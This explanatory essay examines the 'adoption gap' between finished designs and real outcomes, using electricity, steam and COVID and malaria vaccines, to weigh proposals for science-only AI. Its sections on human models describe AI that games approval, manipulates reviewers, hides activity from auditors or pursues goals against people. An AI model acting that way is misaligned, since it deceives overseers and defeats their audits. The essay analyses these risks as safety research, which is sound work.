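# The adoption gap: why technical breakthroughs do not by themselves change outcomes, and what this means for science-only AI

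## What is the adoption gap, and what has it to do with AI that knows only science?

A newly designed vaccine doesn't protect anyone yet. Its makers still have to test it on volunteers, get a regulator to approve it, raise money for a factory and produce the doses, and then people have to turn up and take them. The COVID-19 vaccines went through these steps unusually fast, but still took most of 2020.

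The adoption gap is the time and effort between a working technical solution and the change that people wanted from it. It affects software and energy as well as vaccines. A program that has been mathematically proven correct makes nobody safer while everyone still runs the old one, and a sound reactor design generates no electricity until someone builds the reactor. The gap matters to AI safety because some researchers have proposed building AI that is excellent at science and engineering but has no understanding of people. Such an AI might produce many good designs, but it is much less clear how many of them would be put to use.

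The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor name the stages in between in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call the development of a new method "invention" and the development of products that people can use "innovation". "Adoption" is the decision of one person, team or firm to use a product. "Diffusion" is the wider social process through which use spreads, and for a disruptive technology it may require new ways of organising firms, or new norms and laws. These terms fit other technologies just as well. A new way of making vaccines is an invention, a vaccine that a clinic can order is an innovation, a health ministry's decision to buy it is adoption, and the share of people with immunity rises slowly through diffusion.

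A design can seem to be "working", in the definition's sense, until people use it. Epic, which sells software to hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate when the company validated it. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and so whether someone had already spotted the sepsis. Some of the time between design and outcome is therefore useful, because people spend it finding out that the design does not work.

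### Why leave people out?

A human model is any representation inside an AI of how people think, what they want or how they will react. A chatbot trained on human writing has a detailed one, while a program that predicts protein shapes has almost none.

Most plans for making advanced AI safe rely on human models. The AI learns what people want from what they say, do or approve of, and then tries to deliver it. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) gave several reasons to be wary of this and called for more work on AI that doesn't use human models. They distinguish what people would want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approving a proposal that looks good. An AI trained on approval learns the procedure. If it then pursues approval very effectively, it can produce proposals that people approve of but wouldn't want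 on reflection. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once somebody optimises for it.

Their main worry is about audits. Suppose a city wants an AI to design its mass transit system, and the engineers are fairly sure, but not certain, that the AI is safe. They test it on data from made-up cities, then from stranger made-up cities, and each time it produces a reasonable design with good arguments for it. How far this should reassure them depends on whether the AI has a model of its reviewers. An AI that knows about transit but nothing about reviewers has little chance of pleasing them except with a good design. If it also knows what reviewers like, it can please them with a design that merely looks good, and they cannot easily tell the difference because they are relying on their own judgement to test it.

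Bayes' rule makes the point exact. Let G stand for "the design is good" and S for "the design satisfies the reviewers". Then

P(G | S) = P(S | G) P(G) / [P(S | G) P(G) + P(S | not G) P(not G)].

If an AI knows about its reviewers, a bad design is more likely to satisfy them, which means P(S | not G) is higher. Other things being equal, this lowers P(G | S), so the reviewers' approval is weaker evidence that the design is good. Kumar and Garrabrant describe the problem in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. In their account, the more the AI's output reflects the auditors' judgement, the less independent the audit is. They compare it to an exam, where the mark of a student who has studied only past papers reflects skill at passing exams rather than knowledge of the subject.

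Building an AI without a human model does not entirely remove this problem. If the engineers repeatedly reject a flawed design, fix the AI and try again, they gradually select for systems whose flaws they fail to notice. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection pressure is weaker, because it acts only once per round of debugging, whereas an AI with a human model can optimise against the reviewers all the time.

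Bugs are another reason to withhold information about people from an AI. Developers may have a correct theory of safe AI and still implement it wrongly, so they would like every system close to the intended one to be safe too. With a misplaced minus sign in its objective, an AI meant to solve puzzles becomes bad at puzzles, or fails in some similarly abstract way, but one meant to satisfy human preferences may work to bring about what people least want. The worst outcomes depend on information about people, so an AI without that information is less likely to cause them by accident. Outsiders could also blackmail an AI that accurately represents its owners' values and cares about them.

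Manipulation is the reason that comes up most often in later discussion. An AI with a good psychological model of people can better predict which mistakes they will make and which loopholes they will overlook, which helps it hide its activity from them or talk them into things. Kumar and Garrabrant think that, in the space of possible designs, AIs that model people are close to AIs that manipulate them. They also raise two more speculative concerns. A sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer, and an AI that predicts human reasoners might come to contain agents with their own aims, though Kumar and Garrabrant think human models add only a little to the second risk.

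They did not present any of this as decisive. They concluded that developers should decide early whether to model humans, because it should be done either very well or not at all. They also conceded that avoiding it entirely is hard. A transit system is for passengers, so even a description of the task contains information about people, and an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever set it.

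### STEM AI

"Science-only AI" means any AI that its developers confine to science, engineering and mathematics and keep from modelling people. The simplest concrete version is STEM AI (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), which Hubinger (2020) described in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. In that proposal, developers train a model purely on abstract problems from those fields and use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting what a model is computing, to make sure that it is not modelling anything outside its sandbox.

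Hubinger did not think the restriction alone made an AI safe. The best possible STEM AI would probably still have goals that set it against people, because almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference. He hoped that inspection could keep such goals from developing during training, and that inspection would be easier if the AI had no models of humans. Even then, a model that reasons only about its sandbox might build another model that reasons about the world outside it.

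He also judged each proposal by what he called performance competitiveness, meaning whether the finished system would do the jobs for which people want advanced AI. He thought confining STEM AI to technical problems could massively limit its uses. But he also thought that solving problems such as protein folding or nanotechnology could cure major illnesses and bring larger economic gains than any other form of AI. Those gains might even give the AI's owners a decisive lead over everyone else, which they could use to invest in making other kinds of AI safe.

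Hubinger was more troubled that STEM AI would be of little help in aligning the next AI, since alignment is a problem about people and what they want. STEM AI could then produce powerful technology that makes dangerous AI easier to build, without improving our understanding of how to make it safe. He mentioned one possible solution, whole brain emulation, which means running a working copy of a human brain on a computer, but was unsure it would help. He went directly from solved problems to large benefits without discussing the steps between them.

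Science-only AI is different from "Scientist AI", a newer proposal by Bengio and colleagues (2025) in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals and almost no freedom to act. It would output only its best estimate of how probable something is. The proposal does not exclude knowledge of people. The system would need at least some, because people lie and make mistakes, and it has to separate the truth of a statement from the fact that somebody made it. The adoption-gap objection to an AI without human models therefore does not apply unchanged to Scientist AI.

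### The acute risk period

Usefulness matters so much in this debate because many of the people in it want to use AI to end the acute risk period. This is the time during which someone could build AI that causes a global catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it.

The phrase goes back at least to a December 2017 fundraising appeal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley where Garrabrant worked. Under the heading "Strategic background", MIRI (2017) argued that humanity does not yet know what a good long-run future looks like, so it needs a stable period in which to work that out. It cannot have one while AI might cause a catastrophe within decades, because people would make irreversible decisions in a hurry. The acute risk period therefore has to end first, and MIRI expected that to require some "risk-mitigating technology".

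On this view, the technology would most likely come from advanced AI that works on limited tasks. MIRI expected that a project with such AI could safely automate a "reasonably small set of concrete science and engineering tasks" and that these would be enough. It also wanted the AI to have no more capabilities than the job required, because each extra capability is one more thing to align. In *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, Bensinger later explained that the list described how events would most plausibly go if they went well, and was not a plan for MIRI to build AI.

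MIRI named none of the technologies. Bensinger wrote that some of these topics were sensitive and that the institute had gone back and forth over how to discuss them in public. In the scenario MIRI found most plausible, the project that built the AI would itself end the acute risk period, and it would need a technological lead, strong security and a commitment to the common good. But the appeal does not explain how the project would put the technology to use or how many other people would have to agree, which is where an adoption gap would arise.

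Other writers use the phrase more widely. LessWrong's short wiki entry *Acute Risk Period* applies it to any time in which people can destroy all of civilisation, by nuclear war as well as by AI. The entry describes humanity spreading across the stars as the way out. The proposals for science-only AI concern only the problem of AI.

Some people at the time thought that an AI ignorant of minds could do enough. In Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, described an AI that may model minds only in certain approved and limited ways, named after the behaviourist psychologists, who avoided talking about what goes on inside the head. He thought that such an AI, if it was extremely good with material objects and technology, could still bring about some kinds of "pivotal achievement", now called a pivotal act, which is a single action by one actor that would end the acute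 risk period. He acknowledged that the restriction was very severe and would close off some obvious routes to progress on alignment. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented on Arbital that it would be shocking if people accepted so large a loss of usefulness for the sake of safety, and that doing so would seem to require a very well-coordinated world, or a very well-coordinated group taking over the world.

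### The worry about usefulness

Kumar and Garrabrant raised the difficulty themselves in the "Usefulness" section of their essay. An AI that models people can use their preferences to find out what would be worth doing. If the AI doesn't model people, humans must turn each useful task into a precise specification that does not mention people, either alone or with the help of other AI that doesn't model people.

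Kumar and Garrabrant then supposed that an AI had solved theorem proving, or atomically precise manufacturing, which means building objects by putting each atom exactly where it should go. They asked how anyone would get from there to a better future, and had no ready answer. Giving such a system to everyone, or to a few people, does not obviously lead to a world in which human values are realised, because the system does not contain those values. *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) transcribes a conversation between Garrabrant and Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind. In his summary of that conversation, Shah made a similar point, that systems that do not model people will have a hard time with many useful tasks.

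This worry overlaps with the adoption gap but is not the same. Kumar and Garrabrant were mostly concerned with what to ask of the AI and whose values would guide the use of what it made. The adoption gap is a problem even when people ask for the right thing. A research group may know that it wants a vaccine against a certain virus and get a perfect design from its AI, but it must still run trials, manufacture the vaccine and persuade a reluctant public to take it.

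### The argument in five premises

Applied to the acute risk period, the adoption gap yields an argument against relying on science-only AI:

1. Ending the acute risk period takes changed outcomes in the world, and designs alone do not change outcomes.
2. Testing, approval, finance, manufacture, persuasion and coordination lie between a design and a changed outcome.
3. These steps take most of the time, or decide the result.
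4. An AI without human models cannot help with them.
5. People cannot do them well enough or fast enough without such help.

If all five hold, science-only AI is strategically weak. It could be safe and excellent at science and still do little to end the dangerous period.

Narayanan and Kapoor are the obvious people to cite in support of the claims about what comes after a design. They argue that there are speed limits at every stage after invention. Safety testing and regulation slow high-stakes uses, and elsewhere people and organisations need time to change how they work. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy often requires experiments on people, which societies will not allow anyone to scale up quickly. They expect these limits to apply even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. But they reject much of the reasoning that makes the acute risk period seem urgent. They regard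 the usual concept of superintelligence as incoherent, and they think that drastic measures against it could make things worse. Someone can therefore accept premises 2 and 3 on the basis of their arguments and still believe that there is no acute risk period to end.

Premise 3 also contains two claims. The first is about delay, and we can check it by counting how many of the years between an idea and its effect came after the design was finished. The second is about vetoes. A regulator can refuse a permit in an afternoon and a town can vote down a reactor in a day, so evidence that a step is quick does not show that it is easy to pass.

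Premise 4 groups together very different kinds of work. Turning a laboratory recipe into a factory process is chemistry and engineering, and working out how many volunteers a trial needs is statistics. A science-only AI might do both, perhaps better than anyone now can. Bargaining with a supplier, persuading a parliament to pay, and calming a parent who is frightened of side effects are different, because success depends on how particular people think and react. Much of the work falls somewhere in between. For example, a trial plan has to allow for volunteers who forget their pills or drop out. An AI could treat this as a number, say one volunteer in five, without modelling why it happens. Whether that number counts as a human model depends on how strictly the developers draw the line. The stricter they are, the more of the work falls under premise 4.

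Premise 5, which usually goes unstated, is that people working without AI would be too slow or too clumsy at testing, financing and arguing for new technologies in this case. The conclusion depends on it because people have done all of these things without AI throughout history, so an AI's inability to help does not mean the work will not get done. How slow is too slow depends on how soon somebody else could build the dangerous kind of AI. Ten years of trials, permits and negotiations would be acceptable if that were thirty years away, but far too long if it were three.

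## How long have major inventions taken to change economies?

A claim that an invention took forty years to change the economy may refer to the time from invention to first use, from first use to widespread use, or from widespread use to a measurable rise in productivity (output per unit of labour, machinery and other inputs). For electricity, these periods differed greatly in length. Michael Faraday built a crude generator in 1831, but Thomas Edison did not start selling electric power until 1882. According to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), a history of the change from steam to electricity, an American factory was probably running machines on electric power within a year. Electricity did not supply half the power in American factories until about 1919, and productivity surged only in the 1920s.

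### Why electric motors did so little at first

The economic historian Paul David made electricity the standard example of a technology that is slow to raise productivity around 1990, when economists were wondering why computers had not done more for the economy. He pointed out that dynamos, or electric generators, had been just as disappointing for nearly forty years after Edison's first power station, and he attributed this to the layout of factories.

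In most factories before electricity, a single large steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. Devine describes the drawbacks. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and all the shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use. Workers spent a lot of time oiling the shafts and tightening the belts. When a shaft broke, work stopped in the whole room.

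At first, factory owners put an electric motor where the steam engine had been. In 1895, one motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. The mill could now get its power from a dam upriver, but little had changed inside the building. Many owners who needed a lot of power had no reason to switch, because in the early 1890s a large steam engine was still cheaper to run.

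Factories next adopted "group drive", in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft, and then "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. David and Wright (1999) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that unit drive made much more difference because it removed the heavy shafts overhead. Owners could then put up lighter, single-floor buildings and place the machines in the order in which the work passed through them. Materials moved through the factory faster, and workers could rearrange one department without shutting down the rest, so the gains went well beyond the savings on fuel.

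The owners waited partly because their old factories still worked and replacing them would not have paid. Electricity also stayed expensive until after 1914, when large regional utilities brought the price down. Political changes helped the utilities by freeing them from regulation by individual towns and making it easier to raise money. In the investment boom of the 1920s, owners built new plants, which they could design around unit drive. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Manufacturing productivity growth rose to more than 5% a year, after about three decades at less than 1%.

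Electricity was only part of the cause. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and hourly industrial wages, relative to prices, were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than ten years earlier. Employers therefore had more reason to increase each worker's output. David and Wright think the surge came from the combination of new factories and a new labour market.

Little of this delay came from a failure of persuasion, and cheaper electricity did more to change factory owners' minds than a better argument would have. A science-only AI could perhaps have designed the single-storey factory in 1890, along with cheaper power stations. Neither that AI nor one that understood people could have made it profitable to knock down a good building.

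### Steam took even longer

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam did not match water as a source of power in Britain until 1830. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, worked out how much it added to economic growth. (A general-purpose technology is one, such as steam, electricity or computing, that most of the economy uses and that keeps improving.) He used growth accounting, which divides growth among its sources. The contribution of a type of machinery has two parts:

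contribution = (the machinery's share of national income × growth in the machinery per worker) + savings as its services get cheaper.

Between 1850 and 1870, the income from steam engines in mills and mines was about 1.2% of national income, and steam power per worker grew by 5.2% a year. Multiplying the two gives about 0.06 percentage points of growth a year. Cheaper steam power added another 0.06, and railways added 0.26. Steam's total contribution of 0.38 points was the highest in any period Crafts studied. It was only 0.02 points between 1800 and 1830, at the height of what most people think of as the Industrial Revolution.

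Crafts put the delay after Watt's engine at about 80 years, twice as long as for electricity. In the published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004), he put the peak at about a hundred years after Watt. Both figures fit a peak between 1850 and 1870, which is 81 to 101 years after the patent. His method leaves out indirect benefits, such as the advantages of grouping factories in cities, but he thinks these also came mostly after 1850.

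Steam spread slowly for a different reason than electricity did. Watt's engines worked at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. High-pressure engines eventually cut coal use per horsepower by more than half, but they needed better boilers and were not profitable in textile mills until the 1840s. A mill owner who kept his water wheel in 1820 was usually making a sensible choice. For much of the 80 years, then, unfinished engineering held steam back, and a science-only AI might shorten that kind of delay.

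### Records from many countries

Steam and electricity could be unusual cases, so economists have also compared many technologies at once. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that, on average, countries adopted them 45 years after they were invented. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average of 42 years.

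Historical records often don't begin at the moment a technology reached a country. Comin and Mestieri inferred the date from the way its use grew afterwards. Leaving out their adjustments for income and for conditions in the country as a whole, the equation is

y = a + bt + c ln(t − τ − D).

Here y is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in use, t is the current year, τ is the year the technology was invented, and D is the adoption lag, the number of years it took to reach the country. a differs between countries and mainly reflects how intensively they use the technology, while b and c describe the technology itself. The logarithm on the right-hand side rises steeply at first and then flattens out. A longer lag moves the curve to the right, and heavier use moves it up. If telephone use is levelling off in one country and still rising steeply in another that is otherwise similar,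 telephones must have reached the second country later.

The figure of 42 years is the average time until a technology arrives in a country, which may be long before most people there use it. The average includes many poor countries where technologies arrived long after they were common elsewhere.

Lags have become much shorter over the past two centuries, and they have shrunk fastest in poor countries. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, added newer technologies to the data. These are some of their estimates:

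| Technology | Year of invention used | Average adoption lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Digital technologies arrived quickly, but solar power took longer than the telephone. Some of this difference comes from the choice of starting date. Fink and colleagues count solar power from a cell that Bell Labs made in 1954, and electric cars from a General Motors prototype, but they count 4G from its commercial launch in Norway, after years of development. Digital technologies probably do have shorter lags, but the table exaggerates the contrast.

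Comin and Mestieri found that non-Western countries used technologies about half as intensively as Western ones on average, and that this gap was wider for recent inventions than for those of 200 years ago. They attribute much of the growth in the income gap between rich and poor countries in the twentieth century to differences in how intensively countries used technologies, rather than to how late the technologies arrived. Fink and colleagues found that the gap in use has been closing for mobile networks since 1990, but they counted everyone within reach of a signal, whether or not they had a phone.

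### The productivity J-curve

Productivity statistics can also be misleading while a new technology is spreading, as Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained in their 2021 paper *The Productivity J-Curve*. A firm that buys computers must also retrain its staff, reorganise its work and write new procedures. These changes are a form of investment, since they cost money now and pay off later. But national statistics mostly leave them out because they produce know-how instead of buildings or machines.

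Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a day. It takes ten of them off production for a year to redesign how the firm works. Output falls to 90 units with the same number of workers, so measured productivity drops by 10%, although the ten are producing something valuable. The next year the ten return to production, and the 100 workers make 120 units a day. Measured productivity rises by a third, which overstates the improvement because some of the extra output is a return on the previous year's unrecorded investment. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

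Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated the size of this hidden investment from firms' stock-market values. After adjusting for the part connected with computer hardware and software, they found that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figures showed.

The J-curve explanation differs partly from David's. The factories he described, with motors on the old shafts, really were little better than before, whereas a firm at the bottom of the J-curve may be doing well in ways that statisticians don't record. Weak productivity figures soon after an invention are therefore poor evidence that it has failed, and no evidence that it will succeed. Without a separate estimate of the hidden investment, anyone could use the J-curve to excuse a technology that doesn't work.

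### Will AI be any faster?

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor use this history to argue that limits on the speed of the steps after invention will spread AI's economic effects over decades. One reason is that much of an organisation's knowledge is not written down, so developers may have to learn how to apply AI separately in each industry, or even in each firm. They also cite their earlier list of about 50 high-stakes uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, most of which still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

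They also object to measuring adoption by counting users. A survey found that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. But most people used AI so rarely that it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, and the estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Trying a free chatbot is also much easier than buying a computer was in the early 1980s. Hours of use are closer to what Comin and Mestieri call depth of use, which is where countries differed most in the twentieth century.

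*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, disputes the comparison, arguing that AI is more like social media, search engines or smartphones, which spread within years. It also points out that a survey of adults misses the AI that companies build into their own systems, and probably the heaviest individual users too. Its evidence of faster change comes mostly from software. Some companies now write very little code by hand, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has written about 90% of its own code.

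The criticism of the survey is fair, and figures from August 2024 are a poor guide to how much people use AI at the end of 2026. The comparison with smartphones is weaker, because most people could use a smartphone without reorganising their workplace. AI is also easier to adopt in software than in many other industries. A company that uses its own programming tool to improve that tool doesn't need a regulator's permission or a new factory, and its programmers can often test the results at once. Rapid adoption in software is therefore weak evidence of how quickly hospitals or power stations will adopt AI.

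The critic accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about the speed of diffusion, and that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. The critic's main objection is that the slowness of institutions is evidence about the institutions and very little evidence about the technology. Earlier inventions gave people better tools to think and work with, while AI can do some of the thinking itself.

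The best reason to expect AI to spread faster than electricity is that a sufficiently capable AI might speed up its own adoption by helping to redesign factories, retrain workers and rewrite contracts, which electric motors could not do. This reason applies only in part to a science-only AI, which lacks models of humans. It might plan a factory's new layout, but it would be of little use in training the workers or negotiating with their union.

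Narayanan and Kapoor have since restated their view with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that human and organisational change will determine how fast it changes the economy. They also criticise people who identify an obstacle without asking whether it could be reduced. If AI speeds up drug discovery so much that clinical trials become the bottleneck, they want to know whether trials could be faster, for example by doing some testing in computer simulations, and whether regulators could work differently. On this view, major inventions took decades to change economies partly because of how institutions happened to work, and some of that delay could be avoided.

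### A whole economy or a few users

Nearly all of this evidence is about whole economies, but ending the acute risk period might only require adoption by a few governments or a single laboratory, depending on the technology. Users with a pressing need have often adopted inventions decades before everyone else. Tin mines in Cornwall, where coal was very expensive, were using high-pressure steam engines in the early nineteenth century, long before such engines made sense in textile mills. Printers and clothing makers were among the first to use electric motors because they needed clean, steady power. By late 1886, four years after Edison began selling electricity, 250 motors designed by Frank Sprague were running in cities across the United States.

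Forty years is therefore far too pessimistic as a default estimate for a technology that one determined group could use alone. The figure is more relevant to a safety method that every AI developer would have to adopt, since a single developer who refused might keep the danger going. Even then, the averages leave out inventions that never spread, such as those that regulators banned or that nobody wanted to pay for. Comin and Mestieri chose major technologies with good records in both rich and poor countries, and an invention that was never adopted has no adoption lag to average.

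## How much of the delay comes after the design is finished?

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to get from the first idea to the first patient, and designing it takes three of those years. If an AI could design the drug instantly, patients would still wait seven years.

In general, if design takes a fraction d of the total time and AI makes it s times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / [(1 − d) + d/s]

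times faster. With d = 0.3, designing ten times faster makes the whole process 1.37 times faster, and designing infinitely fast makes it only 1.43 times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer helps little if much of a program has to run in sequence.

The remaining fraction, 1 − d, is the share of time spent on testing, approval, scale-up and diffusion after the design is finished. Seven years is a realistic figure for medicine, since a new drug typically spends that long in human testing alone, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. But the formula assumes that a better design does not shorten the later stages, and optimists about AI dispute this.

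### A vaccine designed in two days

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine is an extreme case. It contains messenger RNA (mRNA) that instructs the recipient's cells to make the spike protein from the virus's surface, which the immune system then learns to recognise. Moderna could therefore begin designing the vaccine as soon as it had the virus's genetic sequence. According to the fact-checking site Gigafact, it finished two days after Chinese scientists put the sequence online.

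| Date | Event | Days since the sequence came out |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Scientists publish the sequence | 0 |
| 13 January | Moderna fixes the design | 2 |
| 7 February | Moderna finishes the first batch for trials | 27 |
| 16 March | The first volunteer gets a dose | 65 |
| 27 July | The large final trial (phase 3) begins | 198 |
| 18 December | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises emergency use | 342 |
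| 31 December | Moderna has delivered 17.8 million doses | 355 |
| 23 February 2021 | Moderna has delivered over 45 million doses | 409 |

The delivery figures, which cover only the United States, come from Moderna's testimony to the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2021).

Designing the vaccine took two of the 342 days before authorisation, or 0.6%, so an AI that designed it instantly would have saved two days. Making the first doses and preparing the first trial took another 63 days, and trials and review took the remaining 277, or 81%.

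The result is very different if we count from an earlier date. Moderna could work so quickly because other researchers had spent years learning how to use mRNA and how to keep the spike protein in a useful shape. In 2005, for example, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to alter mRNA so that it provoked less inflammation. Counting from then, research took about 94% of the time until authorisation, and an AI that did it all instantly would have delivered the vaccine in about a sixteenth of the time. The 0.6% is a fair estimate of what faster design could have added in 2020, when the science was ready, but it doesn't measure the value of the earlier research.

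### How Operation Warp Speed saved time

A company developing a vaccine normally finishes one stage before paying for the next. Most candidates fail, so equipping a factory for a vaccine that might not work would be reckless. Operation Warp Speed, which the US government launched in May 2020, used public money to make this much less risky. *Preparing for Launch*, by Fist, Burga and Hwang, describes the program's use of market-shaping (such as promising to buy doses), coordination across the government and streamlined regulation. They say the process took nine months, more than ten times faster than normal.

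If trials take nine months and preparing a factory takes eight, doing them one after the other takes seventeen months. Starting both at once cuts the total to nine months without speeding up either one.

Moderna was already working this way before the programme had a name. Moderna's *Developing COVID-19 Vaccines in Record Time* (2020) shows that a US government agency, BARDA, awarded the company up to $483 million on 16 April. On 1 May, when only the first small trial had begun, Moderna announced a deal with the manufacturer Lonza, aiming to make up to a billion doses a year. It also hired two firms to put the vaccine into vials (Moderna, *Phase 3 study being conducted in collaboration with NIH and BARDA*) before it knew whether the vaccine prevented disease. By the time the vaccine was authorised, the US government had ordered 200 million doses (Moderna, 2020). Much of this money would have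 been wasted if the vaccine had failed.

These were institutional decisions, and none required a discovery. Any project manager, like a science-only AI, could have worked out that overlapping the stages would save time. The hard part was getting officials to risk wasting billions of dollars. Officials accepted that risk within a few months and without help from AI, which is evidence against the premise that people are too slow at this kind of work. But the pandemic was visible to everyone, and they might not have acted as quickly against a danger that experts still disputed.

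### Doses that came late, and doses that people refused

The delay continued after authorisation. *Global Impact of the First Year of COVID-19 Vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) estimates that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths across 185 countries in their first year, using an epidemic model fitted to officially reported COVID-19 deaths. The estimate rises to 19.8 million when the model is fitted to excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, which include many that official counts missed.

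They also estimated that about 600,000 more people would have lived if every country had met the World Health Organization's target of vaccinating 40% of its population by the end of 2021. That is only about 3% of the larger total, but meeting the target would have more than doubled the number of deaths prevented in low-income countries. The main problem in those countries in 2021 was a shortage of doses, because richer countries had bought most of the early supply.

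The United States had plenty of doses, and every adult could get one free from April 2021. KFF, an American health policy organisation, estimated in 2022 that vaccination could have prevented about 234,000 COVID-19 deaths in the country between June 2021 and March 2022, around 60% of adult deaths from the disease in that period. The figure includes some people who had trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work, as well as people who refused the vaccine. Designing the vaccine faster or making more of it would not have changed the fact that many Americans refused it.

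### The malaria vaccine that took 34 years

Scientists at the company that is now GSK created RTS,S in 1987. In October 2021, it became the first malaria vaccine that the World Health Organization recommended for wide use.

Much of that time went into improving the vaccine. The malaria parasite has thousands of genes and changes form as it moves through the body, which makes it a much harder target than a coronavirus. The developers tried the vaccine with different adjuvants, ingredients that strengthen the immune response. In a small trial reported in 1997, one version protected six of seven volunteers, but the developers later switched to another adjuvant. They changed the design based on trial results, so there was no clear point at which it was finished.

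The delay was long even after researchers had settled on a version of the malaria vaccine. The phase 3 trial ran from 2009 to 2014 and included more than 15,000 infants and young children in seven African countries. Among the older children, four doses prevented about 36% of malaria cases over roughly four years. European regulators gave a favourable opinion in 2015, but the trial had also found more meningitis among vaccinated children, possibly by chance. The World Health Organization asked for large pilot programmes, which began only in 2019 and did not confirm the increase in meningitis. In January 2024, Cameroon became the first country outside the pilots to offer the vaccine routinely.

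Even if we count everything before 2009 as design, 15 of the 37 years from 1987 to 2024 came after the design was finished. Instant design would have made the process about two and a half times faster, a far larger gain than in Moderna's case, but children would still have waited 15 years. Malaria kills several hundred thousand people a year, most of them young children in Africa. African governments could not pay much for a vaccine, so GSK had little commercial reason to hurry, and nobody set up a program like Operation Warp Speed for malaria.

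### Why Amodei still expects a large speed-up

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, agrees that intelligence is often not what holds progress back. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he compares it to an air force that has run out of planes, where hiring more pilots doesn't help much. He lists five factors that limit what extra intelligence can achieve:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow no faster for a clever experimenter, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
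- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei's examples of technologies held back in this way include nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- The laws of physics put absolute limits on some things, such as how fast anything can travel.

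Amodei predicts that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. He thinks about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. Such discoveries often come later than they need to. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took about another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. He argues that if enough talented researchers could make these discoveries ten times as often, most other progress would follow.

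He also expects the limits to loosen over time. An AI might invent laboratory tests that replace some animal experiments, for example, or help improve the system of clinical trials.

His answer about the trials themselves is partly that many can run at once. If developing a drug takes a year, each drug is delayed by a year, but a thousand can go through development together. The speed-up formula applies to a single project, so it doesn't refute a forecast about the whole of medicine. During the acute risk period, however, a group may need one particular technology before a deadline, and it has to wait for that technology's slowest stage no matter how many others are advancing at the same time.

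Amodei writes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines in nine months and arguably should have done so in about two. Moderna's vaccine was authorised nine months after the first volunteer received it. Two months after that first dose was mid-May 2020, before the phase 3 trial began. Regulators would have had early evidence that the vaccine produced antibodies, but none from a large trial that it prevented disease. Approval then might have saved many lives, since the vaccine turned out to work very well. But it would have been a gamble, and a government that regularly approved vaccines on such early evidence would sometimes give millions of people something useless or harmful.

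The AI in his forecast is also very different from a science-only AI. It can use the internet, order materials and direct people, and millions of copies can work at once. Some of the help he expects, such as reforming clinical trials, depends on working with people, so only part of his optimism applies to an AI without models of humans.

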